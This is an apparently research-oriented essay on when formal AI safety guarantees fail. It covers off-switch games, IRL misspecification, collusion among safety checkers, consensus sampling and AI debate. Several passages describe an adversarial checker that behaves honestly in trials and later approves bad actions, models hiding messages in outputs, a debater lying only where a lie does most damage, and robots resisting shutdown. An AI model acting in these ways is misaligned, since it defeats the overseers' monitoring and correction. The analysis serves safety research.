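| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI system always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The average payoff overall is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI system instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So even though she is perfectly rational and the two want the same thing, the best joint policy has the AI system sometimes act without asking her.

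Garber and colleagues proved that the AI system can always defer without loss if it has no relevant information that the person lacks. They also found cases in which it defers less often when the person knows more. Extra information never lowers the expected payoff of the best joint policy, but it can change how often the AI system defers under that policy. A designer who narrows the gap in knowledge without closing it therefore can't assume that the AI system will defer more often.

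*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines the assumptions that the game lasts one round, that the person is rational and that asking her carries no penalty. If there are 100 rounds and she rejects the robot's first proposal by telling it to shut down, the robot has a reason to stay on, because 99 rounds remain to find something she would like. Letting her say "wait" as well as "shut down" restores the result, since a rational person would then ask for a shutdown only if no other action was worth trying.

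In the example with payoffs of +10 and −10, suppose the inconvenience of each request lowers the payoff by c. When b is 0.6, waiting is worth 6 − 10p − c and remains best while 10p + c is less than 4, so the robot will keep asking even if requests are fairly inconvenient. But when b is 0.99, the margin is only 0.1 even if the person never errs, so a small inconvenience is enough to make the robot stop asking.

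Freedman and Gleave point out that their disobedient robots usually paused or looked for more information, and were unlikely to carry out the action the person had just rejected. They suggest that researchers define an approximate form of corrigibility (willingness to accept correction and shutdown) and try to bound its effect on safety. One commenter objected that human irrationality does little harm if the robot has an accurate model of it, and that a wrong model is more serious. Freedman and Gleave's examples mostly involve robots with accurate models, so the mild disobedience they found doesn't answer Carey's objection.

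Others have tried to avoid relying on the robot's uncertainty. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent several separate utility functions in a fixed order of priority and proves that it is corrigible in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. The theorem still assumes that the agent really has those utility functions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) similarly objects that the original off-switch result applies only to an AI system that is already trying to maximise a person's utility, which developers do not yet know how to ensure. If that assumption is false, no amount of slack in p helps.

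### Conclusions that fail at the smallest violation

Some conclusions have no useful sensitivity bound. For example, the certain robot stops waiting as soon as p is greater than zero. Carey found another example in a scheme that rewards a robot for shutting down with exactly what it would have expected to get by continuing. This makes the robot indifferent to the off switch, so even the slightest gain or loss from avoiding the switch determines whether it accepts shutdown. A designer can't rely on this indifference, because no engineering tolerance is small enough to maintain it.

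The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. A learner needs a model of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour, and no such model is exactly right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how wrong the inferred preferences can be when the model is slightly wrong. It measures this error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the inferred and true preferences rank all courses of action alike. The paper proves that an error below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed if the learner is wrong by any amount about how much people discount future rewards or about how actions affect the world. At 0.5, the inferred preferences are nearly unrelated to the true ones.

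A person can choose between something worth 900 to her now and something she will value at 1,001 next year. She discounts a year's delay by a factor of 0.9, so the later option is worth 900.9 to her today, and she slightly prefers it. A learner knows the value of the first option and can tell from how often she picks each one that the gap in present value is 0.9. But it assumes a discount factor of 0.91, so it calculates the later option's value next year as 900.9/0.91 = 990. At her true discount factor, that would be worth only 891 today, so choosing by the learned values would give her the option she likes less. If the learner's discount factor were wrong by only 0.0001, a similar reversal would occur with amounts 100 times larger and the same gap of 0.9. However small the error, it can reverse some finely balanced preferences.

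Some false assumptions do less damage. Learners also assume a "temperature", which describes how randomly people choose. Skalse and Abate note that an error in this number, however large, does no harm, because it multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same constant and leaves their ranking unchanged. In a later, broader paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they ask how much error one must remove from a model before its inferences are accurate.

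Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too proved a negative result: in settings with continuous actions, a person's behaviour can differ from the model by as little as one likes and still lead to a very large error. But their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that the learner happens to observe, which they consider unlikely unless somebody arranges it. They then proved a sensitivity bound under an extra condition called strong log-concavity:

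average squared error in the learned values ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the average divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's, and c is a constant from the condition. Roughly, the condition requires that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to choose vanilla. When the condition holds, halving D halves the bound. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, but in their experiments, including some with real people's demonstrations, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the learned rewards.

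These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's, partly because the two groups measure error differently. In the example above, the learner's estimate of 990 is close by Hong and colleagues' measure, because it is within about 1% of the true value of 1,001, but badly wrong by Skalse and Abate's, because it reverses the person's ranking. Skalse and Abate's measure seems more relevant to a machine that will act on what it has learned, though the reversal in this case leaves her only 0.9 worse off. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of rewards fits the data best, which is rarely true, and leave open whether log-concavity usually holds.

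Another way to get a bound is to restrict the kind of error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only that some reward near the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour, as when a person is slightly mistaken about the goal of a task. It proves that the learned reward then carries over to new settings about as well as the demonstrator's mistaken one. The theorem does not cover people whose behaviour no nearby reward would explain. Skalse and Abate suggest ruling out in advance the finely balanced preferences that cause the problem, but warn that one must then be sure the person's true preferences are not among them.

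### The probability that an assumption is false

When nobody has a sensitivity bound, one can still ask how likely the assumptions are to be true. Let F be the event that the system fails and A the event that every assumption holds. Either A is true or it isn't, so

P(F) = P(F | A) P(A) + P(F | not A) P(not A)

The guarantee states that P(F | A) is at most ε. It says nothing about P(F | not A), which could be as high as 1. Therefore

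P(F) ≤ ε + P(not A)

Suppose that ε is 0.000001 and there is a 1% chance that some assumption is false. The bound is their sum, 0.010001. Strengthening the proof so that ε falls to one in a billion lowers the bound to 0.010000001, an improvement of about a hundredth of one per cent. Reducing the doubt about the assumptions to 0.5% instead lowers the bound by almost half. Beyond a certain point, a designer gains much more from testing the assumptions than from improving the proof.

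This bound is useless if the assumption is too exact. The three checkers' errors are almost certainly not perfectly independent, for example, so P(not A) is close to 1. A designer can instead use a sensitivity bound for violations up to some size and add the probability of a larger violation. If the designer is 99.9% sure that κ is at most 0.0009, the chance that a bad action gets through is at most 0.003 + 0.001 = 0.004.

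*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) used the same equation to criticise estimates of very unlikely catastrophes. Its example is a report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in 1,000 of disaster. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. If the disaster happened, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than bad luck.

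They divide the ways in which an argument can fail into flaws of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because of its theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had adequate physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. An error of calculation destroyed a Mars probe in 1999, when one program supplied imperial units to another that expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues write the probability that an argument is free of all three faults as

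P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

where T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is, and C that the calculation is correct. An invalid proof is a fault in C, while unrealistic assumptions belong to T and M. Suppose the three probabilities are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.999. The chance of a flaw somewhere is about 6.0%. If a proof checker such as Lean then made the calculation certain, that chance would fall only to about 5.95%.

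Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. One influential analysis estimated a risk of less than two in a billion per year that a collider at Brookhaven would produce a dangerous form of matter. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, so here too the argument was flawed but its conclusion seems to have been right. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist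 who studied the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a risk below 10⁻⁴⁰. No one could be confident enough in the underlying physics to justify such a low overall probability.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though we can't be perfectly sure that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Without any plausible way for that to happen, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel. A more serious difficulty is that P(F | not A) is usually a guess. They concede that people have very little idea what value to give it for a collider. For an AI system, it might be small if the system has other safeguards, or close to 1 if an attacker can exploit the false assumption.

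A second argument can reduce the doubt if it rests on different assumptions. Suppose a system has two guarantees, each with an ε of 0.000001 and a 1% chance of a false assumption. The system's probability of failure is at most the sum of the two values of ε plus the probability that both guarantees rest on false assumptions. If the doubts are independent, this is 0.000002 + 0.0001, or about one in 10,000. Ord and colleagues praise an analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for combining arguments in this way. The first argument is that any black holes would evaporate. The second is that stable black holes would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, which they would have to do for the collider's to be dangerous when those made by cosmic rays are not. The third is that, even if the first two are wrong, the long lives of certain stars show that dangerous black holes do not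 form.

But the objection to combining checkers also applies to combining guarantees. If both guarantees assume that the checkers are honest, a single dishonest checker could defeat both, and the chance that both rest on a false assumption would be close to 1% instead of one in 10,000.

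## Proofs that assume every component is honest

The three checkers' error rate of 0.01 is an average over bad actions. It is a good guide if bad actions keep arriving in the same mixture as in the trial, but not if an attacker chooses them. In the earlier example, all the errors fall on the most difficult tenth of bad actions, and the vote approves 0.28% of bad actions on average. An attacker who submits only difficult ones gets 2.8% of them approved without tampering with the checkers.

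An attacker can do much better if each checker always gives the same verdict on the same action. About three in every 10,000 bad actions then get past the vote every time, and the rest never do. Someone with a private copy of the checkers can try 10,000 variations of a bad action, keep the three or so that work, and submit only those. The 0.000298 figure is still correct for an action picked at random, but for this attacker it only measures how long the search takes.

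When assumptions fail by accident, as when a wire comes loose, a designer can sometimes estimate from experience how often they fail and add that probability to the failure probability stated in the guarantee. An adversary tries to make an assumption fail when it will do the most harm, and to exploit the failure, so past frequencies may be no guide. Jia and Rinard did this on a small scale when they searched for images on which tiny rounding errors changed a network's answer.

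The adversary may also be part of the system. An adversarial component acts, or is selected to act, to make the system fail. It might be a model with a hidden trigger planted by an attacker, or one that training inadvertently rewarded for letting bad actions through.

### The three checkers with an adversary among them

Suppose that one of the three checkers approves every bad action, while the other two are honest and err independently. A bad action now needs only one more approval, so it goes ahead unless both honest checkers reject it:

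1 − 0.99² = 0.0199

This is about 67 times the error rate of a committee of three honest checkers and about twice that of one honest checker working alone, so a single honest checker would have been safer than this committee. If two checkers are adversarial, they form a majority and every bad action goes ahead.

The designer could require all three to approve. Each adversarial checker then removes one factor of 0.01 from the product, as the last column shows:

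| Adversarial checkers | Failure rate, majority vote | Failure rate, unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000298 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Requiring unanimity keeps some protection as long as one checker is honest, but it lets a single adversarial checker block every action by always rejecting. It also blocks more acceptable actions when all the checkers are honest. If each honest checker wrongly rejects 5% of acceptable actions, a majority vote blocks about 0.7% of them and a unanimous vote about 14%. That may be acceptable when a blocked action only causes delay, but when the action is applying a car's emergency brakes, blocking it can cause a crash.

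An adversarial checker could vote honestly throughout the trial, so that researchers measure an error rate of 0.01, and later approve only the few bad actions that matter. A sensitivity bound does not help, because the researchers would also have measured how often pairs of checkers err together while the adversary was behaving well. The figure of 0.0199 is also an average. If the system that proposes actions cooperates with the adversarial checker, and the two know which bad actions an honest checker misses, the system can propose only those.

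### Independence and collusion

Without independence, much less can be proved about a unanimous vote. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposal for layered safeguards on generative AI, proves that the probability that every detector misses a dangerous event is at most the miss rate of the best detector. This holds because whenever all of them miss, the best one misses. The general bound cannot be lower, because the others might miss everything that the best one misses. For checkers with error rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, independence would give 0.00001, but without it the bound is 0.01, the same as for the first checker alone.

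This bound still holds if some checkers are adversarial, because the designer can treat their error rates as 1. But the designer has to know at least one checker's error rate in deployment, which a trial may not reveal if that checker behaves better when tested.

A majority vote of three honest checkers can be worse than a single checker. Suppose the first and second checkers both wrongly approve 0.5% of bad actions, the first and third a different 0.5%, and the second and third another 0.5%. Each checker has an error rate of 1%, but the vote has an error rate of 1.5%, because two checkers approve each of these actions. This is the highest rate possible, since the individual error rates add up to 3% and each wrong vote requires at least two individual errors.

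Real checkers will usually be somewhere between independence and this extreme. Eslamimehr, who calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact", gives a formula for two detectors with miss rates ε₁ and ε₂ whose misses have correlation ρ:

P(both miss) = ε₁ε₂ + ρ√(ε₁(1 − ε₁)ε₂(1 − ε₂))

Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.56 between leading models. Two checkers with that correlation and error rates of 0.01 each would err together with probability 0.0056, which is 56 times the probability if their errors were independent.

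Another of Eslamimehr's results deals with a common cause. Suppose that with probability at most γ something happens that could disable every detector at once, and that otherwise their misses are independent. Then

P(all miss) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × (product of the miss rates)

Adding detectors shrinks the product but leaves γ, the probability of the common cause, unchanged. To prove a failure rate of one in 10,000 from these assumptions, a designer must show that γ is at most one in 10,000.

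A shared defect can make several components adversarial together. Suppose any given model has a 1% chance of being adversarial, in which case it always approves bad actions, and otherwise approves a bad action 1% of the time. If the committee consists of three copies of one model, all three are adversarial with probability 1%, so even a unanimous vote fails slightly more than 1% of the time. If the committee has three different models that become adversarial independently, each approves a bad action with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199, and all three do so about once in 127,000 times. The second figure depends on models becoming adversarial independently, and we have much less evidence for that than for the independence of ordinary mistakes.

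Designers sometimes argue that components are independent because they cannot communicate, but this needs checking. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. These agents were not checkers voting on actions, so we cannot infer from this how often checkers would collude. But it shows that an intention to isolate agents is poor evidence that they are isolated. Isolation would not guarantee independence anyway, since two copies of one model can favour the same bad actions without communicating.

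### Safe parts that form an unsafe whole

Proofs that each component is safe may not establish that the whole system is safe, even if no component is adversarial. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this using a model with capabilities and rules. Under each rule, an agent that has certain capabilities can obtain certain others. A set of capabilities is safe if an agent that starts with it cannot reach a forbidden capability by applying the rules.

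The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule: anyone with both u₁ and u₂ can obtain f. An agent with only u₁ and an agent with only u₂ are each safe, because the rule applies to neither. If they pool their capabilities, they can obtain f. In the earlier example of reading a private file and then sending an email, f would be leaking the file.

The problem cannot arise if every rule has a single precondition, because then the two agents together could reach only what one or the other could reach alone. Testing every pair of agents is also not enough. If the rule required three capabilities held by three different agents, every pair would pass the test even though all three together would fail it.

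Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied similar combinations of privileges for decades. The theorem is a useful warning against inferring that a system is safe because its components are, but Spera overstates its consequences. He writes that a system has no formal guarantee of safety if its designers validate the components separately, however carefully they design them. The theorem shows only that some combinations of safe components are unsafe. If no rule leads to anything forbidden, for instance, every combination is safe.

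Spera also examined 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several tools, and found that 42.6% of them included steps that needed two or more capabilities together. Such steps are therefore common in ordinary work, but the data don't show how often they lead to something dangerous.

The remedy is to check the agents' capabilities in combination. The check starts with all of their capabilities, keeps adding whatever the rules allow until nothing changes, and then looks for anything forbidden. Spera shows that a computer can do this quickly. The check still makes the favourable assumption that the list of rules is complete. If nobody has noticed that u₁ and u₂ together give f, the pair will be classified as safe.

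### The Byzantine generals

Some theorems include a threat model in their premises, which lists what an adversary can do and wants to do. The proof then has to hold for every adversary that fits the model. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) took this approach for computers that have to agree although some of them are faulty.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" describes a commanding general who sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to several lieutenants. Some of these officers, perhaps including the commander, may be traitors, who can send any messages they like. The loyal officers follow an agreed procedure, which should ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

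With three generals, one of them a traitor, no procedure that uses unsigned messages can guarantee both that loyal lieutenants obey a loyal commander and that they do the same thing as each other. Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that he was ordered to retreat. The first lieutenant must attack, because the commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The second honestly reports his order. The first lieutenant has received the same messages as before, so he must attack. By the same reasoning the second must retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

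Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be very suspicious of this informal argument, although its conclusion is correct. They have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and know of no area of mathematics or computer science where informal reasoning is more likely to lead to errors. They refer readers to a rigorous proof.

Four generals can withstand one traitor among them. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of the three reports he has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the same three reports and make the same decision. In general, a procedure that withstands the traitors exists exactly when more than two-thirds of the generals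 are loyal, so withstanding two traitors takes at least seven generals.

The three checkers' majority vote is consistent with this because it assumes a trustworthy count that every part of the system obeys. With such a count, two honest checkers who make no mistakes can outvote one dishonest one. If several computers each counted the votes, a dishonest checker could send "approve" to one and "reject" to another, and the computers might then disagree about whether the action should go ahead.

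If generals can sign their messages so that nobody can forge or alter them, a procedure exists that works with any number of traitors. A commander who signs two different orders is caught when the lieutenants compare them. A lieutenant cannot pass off a false order as the commander's, because he cannot forge the commander's signature.

Lamport and colleagues distinguish between signatures that have to withstand random malfunctions and signatures that have to withstand attackers. For random malfunctions, they suggest a simple method in which each computer has a secret odd number K. The computer signs a message M (also a number) by multiplying it by K and taking the remainder on division by a large power of two. If that power is 2³⁰, a random fault produces the right signature about once in a billion times. But to check the signature, another computer needs the number that reverses multiplication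 by K, and it can quickly calculate K from that number. A malicious computer that can check signatures can therefore forge them every time. Lamport and colleagues refer readers to cryptography for signatures that withstand attackers.

Both theorems still rely on favourable assumptions. The theorem for unsigned messages requires that fewer than a third of the participants be traitors, which is hard to justify if they are all copies of one AI model. With signed messages, the signatures must resist forgery. Both theorems also assume that messages between loyal participants arrive correctly and that a missing message can be detected, which in practice requires limits on delay and roughly synchronised clocks. A participant counts as loyal only if it follows its procedure exactly, which is a demanding condition for a language model.

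The proof also does not establish that the system is safe. The procedure makes loyal participants use the same information, but that information may be wrong. If a faulty sensor supplies a meaningless reading, all the computers will agree on it. Lamport and colleagues recommend using several independent sensors for important readings, which again raises the question of whether they fail together.

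### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, consider a harder problem, in which nobody can tell a bad output from a good one by looking at it. A model might hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture, or a security flaw in a long program. For some ways of hiding a message, there are proofs that no efficient inspection can find it. The paper therefore compares how likely different models are to produce an output, instead of inspecting the output itself.

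There are k models, of which at least s are safe, but the user does not know which. The rest may be adversarial. In each round, the method picks a model at random, draws an output y from it, and calculates the probability with which each of the k models would have produced y. It then accepts y with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

If it rejects y, it tries again. After R rounds without an acceptance, it gives no answer.

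Because the model is chosen at random, the probability of drawing y in a round is the average of the k models' probabilities for y. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance gives the probability that the round outputs y, which is the average of the s smallest of those probabilities. This is at most the average over the s safe models, because the s smallest probabilities have the lowest total of any s of them. So in any round the method produces an unsafe output at most as often as the safe models do on average, and over R rounds at most R times as often.

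Suppose two of three models are safe, and the third always produces a particular picture with a hidden message. Each safe model would produce that picture with probability one in a million. Picking a model at random would release the picture a third of the time. When the third model produces the picture, consensus sampling accepts it about three times in a million. The probability of releasing it is therefore about one in a million per round, and at most one in 100,000 over ten rounds.

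The proof does not assume that the safe models err independently. This is an advantage over the committee of checkers, because the errors of current models are strongly correlated. But the method can't make the output safer than the safe models. If each of them produces something unsafe 1% of the time, ten rounds give a bound of 10%.

The method also has to answer often enough to be useful, which requires the safe models to overlap, meaning that they tend to give similar probabilities to the same outputs. If two safe models out of three overlap by 0.2, on a scale where 1 means they are identical, the probability of no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. This is about 35% for ten rounds and 0.5% for fifty, but going from ten to fifty also makes the bound on risk five times larger. Overlap may be tiny for long texts. If one model always wrote "cannot" and the other always wrote "can't",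 they would never agree on a sentence that needed either, even if both were safe.

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 requests for pictures, with one of three sources hiding a fictitious card number in each of its pictures. Consensus sampling never released a picture with a hidden number. With one round, it gave no answer to 37% of requests, but with four rounds it answered all of them. In this deliberately simple test, both safe sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely. The test does not show what would happen with safe models from different developers.

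Kalai and colleagues say that the assumption of s truly safe models is not "inherently justified". It is more plausible for hidden triggers than for jailbreaks. To use a hidden trigger, an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s of the models. But a single jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, often works on many models from different companies, so the models would fail together. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) develops a version that excludes models it identifies as unsafe for a particular task, but it also assumes a starting group in which safe models outnumber unsafe ones.

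The theorem tolerates a dishonest model, but it also assumes that the user can calculate each model's true probabilities. A user who runs the models can do this, but one who buys access from another company may have to trust the figures that company supplies. If the third model in the example produced the harmful picture but its owner reported a probability of one in a million, all three figures would agree and the method would always accept the picture.

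Finally, the guarantee covers one request at a time. Kalai and colleagues prove that adversarial models can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits in each answer, or two bits when R is 3. Each card number in their test took 67 bits, so their theorem does not rule out leaking a full card number over 34 answers.

### Debate between AI systems

Consensus sampling compares models that could each answer the question, whereas in debate one AI system argues for an answer and another looks for mistakes, so that a person can judge work too complex to check directly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a long computer program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value, the other system defends it by tracing the calculation, and they keep narrowing the dispute until it depends on, say, which version of a library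 is installed. A person can check that without reading the program.

In 2018, Irving and others proved that a person with limited time can use debates between two AI systems to judge very large problems correctly. The theorem allows for one debater to lie, but it assumes that both have unlimited computing power, which is a favourable assumption about the honest debater. Without that assumption, a liar can use an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither debater can find.

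Suppose two debaters are asked whether an enormous number is prime, and it is in fact the product of two large primes. Both can run a quick test that shows the number has factors but doesn't find them. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but not which one. If it chooses a range at random, the dishonest debater divides that range into ten more. The honest debater wins only if its choices happen to lead to a factor, and doing that reliably would amount to being able to factor the number. The same problem arose in earlier experiments with human debaters, so it is not confined to contrived examples.

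Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then choose a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a person judges the last step. The prover gets a larger reward the further off the estimator was, provided that the prover named the right direction.

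In the example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a probability of 0.9. A prover that doesn't know which range contains a factor can't pick out a badly wrong probability, so it earns almost nothing, and a dishonest prover no longer benefits from an obfuscated argument.

An honest prover can now lose, because the estimator can attack a correct argument by doubting every subclaim slightly. If the argument needs all of its subclaims, these doubts add up to a large one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the honest prover has a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

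Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two-thirds did. Overturning the claim means discrediting a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. If one picks that quarter at random, each favourable study changes with probability 1/4 and the conclusion changes for certain, so ρ is 4. In an argument with ten steps that all have to be right, changing one step at random is enough to overturn the conclusion. Each step changes with probability 1/10, so ρ is 10. An honest prover can count on a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters break claims down. When d is 2, that is 1/64 for the studies and 1/1,000 for the ten steps, so training has a much weaker signal in the second case.

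The system needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe. If the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, the estimator defeats them and the person learns nothing. An honest estimator can still defeat false arguments, so a designer who wrongly assumes stability gets a system that rejects good answers, which is much better than one that accepts bad answers.

An earlier version of the paper contained an invalid proof. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others, and this made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's authors, found the error and fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead. The July 2026 version contains the corrected theorem.

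One remaining assumption is that the estimator has more computing power than the prover. The proved upper bound on how much more it needs grows over eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so the prover may use only a few. The proof also shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to find one, because it builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting it against true answers that would take an impossible amount of computing to obtain. Developers would have to rely on training instead. The guarantee assumes that training reaches a point where the estimator responds about as well as it can to the prover, and the prover has chosen its strategy with that response in mind.

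The guarantee also assumes that people judge the final step correctly. The proof treats whatever the human judge decides as the truth, so it doesn't rule out a prover steering the debate towards a common human mistake. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines the full argument a developer would need, lists good human input among the conditions still to be met. It also requires evidence that training explores enough possible strategies, and it restricts the argument to low-stakes settings.

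That restriction is necessary because the debate theorem guarantees only average accuracy across questions. Under its assumptions, the prover answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε, which is 99.5% if ε is 0.001. A prover that lied on one question in 1,000 would satisfy that guarantee. Few people would mind if the lies were scattered at random over homework questions, but the theorem also allows the prover to lie only where a lie would do the most damage.

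## Proofs about learners that may contain adversarial hypotheses

An adversarial component can be a hypothesis inside a learner as well as a separate model or checker. A Bayesian learner keeps a list of hypotheses, gives each a starting probability (its prior), and adjusts these probabilities as evidence comes in. If the list includes every computer program, some will predict well for bad reasons. One might simulate a civilisation whose members realise that somebody outside is using their output as predictions. They could predict accurately for years, building a record as good as an honest hypothesis's, and then lie once, when the lie would gain them most.

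Michael Cohen, a researcher at Oxford, and his co-authors proved two theorems about learners that consider a range of hypotheses broad enough to include adversarial ones. He posted both on forums where specialists could criticize them. Most critics objected to the assumptions, the titles, or the drawbacks of using the results, and they rarely disputed the proofs.

### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI, for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence". It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and BoMAI gets no reward for the remaining steps. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead, so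 that BoMAI can learn from the results.

BoMAI tries to maximise its reward in the current episode only. Anything it causes outside the room happens after the episode has ended, too late to affect that reward. So it seems to have no reason to seek power in the outside world.

Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in this informal argument. BoMAI has to learn where its rewards come from, and two hypotheses fit its experience equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the computer's memory. The first is that the reward is the number the operator typed, and the second is that it is the number stored in a certain memory cell. An agent that believed the second might eventually change the cell by tricking the operator into starting some process after leaving the room.

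They therefore chose a prior that favours the first. Each hypothesis is a program that can use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ memory cells during one, and its prior probability includes a factor of β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. Tracking the outside world during an episode takes extra cells, which a program can avoid by treating that world as frozen until the door opens and catching up afterwards. If β is 1/2, needing 20 extra cells divides a hypothesis's prior probability by about a million.

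A hypothesis is "benign" if, roughly, the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on anything outside the room that BoMAI's actions in that episode affect. The safety theorem has two numbered assumptions:

1. The true description of the world, and of how the mentor behaves, are among BoMAI's hypotheses, with priors above zero.
2. Any sufficiently accurate hypothesis that is not benign uses more memory during an episode than the true one does.

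According to the theorem, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign hypotheses approaches one as β approaches zero. BoMAI always plans with its single most probable hypothesis. With probability one, that hypothesis eventually becomes accurate and stays accurate. If β is small enough, the hypothesis probably also ends up using no more memory than the truth. By the second assumption, an accurate hypothesis that uses no more memory than the truth is benign.

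The first assumption, realizability, makes BoMAI impossible to build, because BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that their design will carry over to practical systems. They offer preliminary evidence for the second assumption, set out in full in a journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021). They looked up the smallest neural networks that had done better than the median on ten simple control tasks. The networks tended to be wider for tasks with more variables, from a width of 8 for a pendulum with three variables to 1,600 for a walking robot with 24. But an easier version of the walking task also had 24 variables and needed a width of only 400. The comparison also doesn't test the assumption, which is about accurate hypotheses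 that are not benign.

### The 2019 review

The first public version used four assumptions and a different prior. Cohen posted it as *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019) before he felt comfortable having it cited. He opened separate comment threads for each assumption, for the sealed room, and for general and minor concerns, and he offered cash prizes for the best comments. Someone who repaired an error would earn about as much as the person who found it. He awarded eight prizes totaling $365, none of them for finding an invalid step in the proof.

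The second-largest prize, $90, went to Paul Christiano for an objection to the prior, which at that stage penalised hypotheses for running slowly rather than for using memory. The penalty ignored the time needed to write the hypothesis down, so a program could compute its predictions for the first N episodes in advance, store them in a vast lookup table, and count as fast.

Christiano estimated that simulating real physics for one episode would take at least 10^15 steps. With β at 0.999, that would divide the prior of the honest simulation by about e^(10^12). The lookup table avoids nearly all of this penalty and needs only a few extra bits to specify N, since a short program can specify an enormous N. The speed penalty would start to matter only when N exceeded the largest number that a program of about 10^12 bits can output, which is far more episodes than anyone could run.

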